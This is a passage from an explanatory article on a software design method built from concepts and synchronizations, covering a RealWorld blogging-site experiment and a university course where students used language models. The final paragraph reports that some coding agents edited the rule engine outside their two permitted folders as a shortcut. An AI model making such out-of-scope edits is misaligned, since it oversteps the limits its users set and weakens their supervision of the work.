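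They tried this on RealWorld, a standard description of a blogging site that programmers have implemented more than 100 times. After writing a version by hand, they had a language model generate another. The model wrote each concept without any information about the rest of the program, and nearly all the concepts worked the first time. The synchronizations took several attempts. Testing showed that some were missing, including the rule that only a comment's author may delete it, which the standard tests don't check. As in the Lua interpreter, the modules were easier to get right than the connections between them.

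The benefit was that the code more closely matched what users see. In conventional versions that Meng and Jackson examined, the code for marking an article as a favourite was split between the modules for articles and users, or placed in one of them. In theirs, it had its own concept. They examined only a few conventional versions, though, and RealWorld is a small application.

*Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course in which students used the method with language models for about 80 individual and 20 team projects. In the teachers' experiments, generating a concept cost less than $0.09 when the model received only the relevant documents, and more than $3 when a commercial agent could explore the whole project. The method's inventors taught the course without a comparison group, so it can't show that students with conventional designs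 would have done worse.

It does give an example of how modules help people supervise agents. Students were supposed to change only two folders, one for concepts and one for synchronizations. Some of their agents edited the engine that runs the rules as a shortcut. The teachers found no case that justified this, and the edits were easy to spot because they were in the wrong folder. Students who relied heavily on agents also lost track of how their own projects worked.
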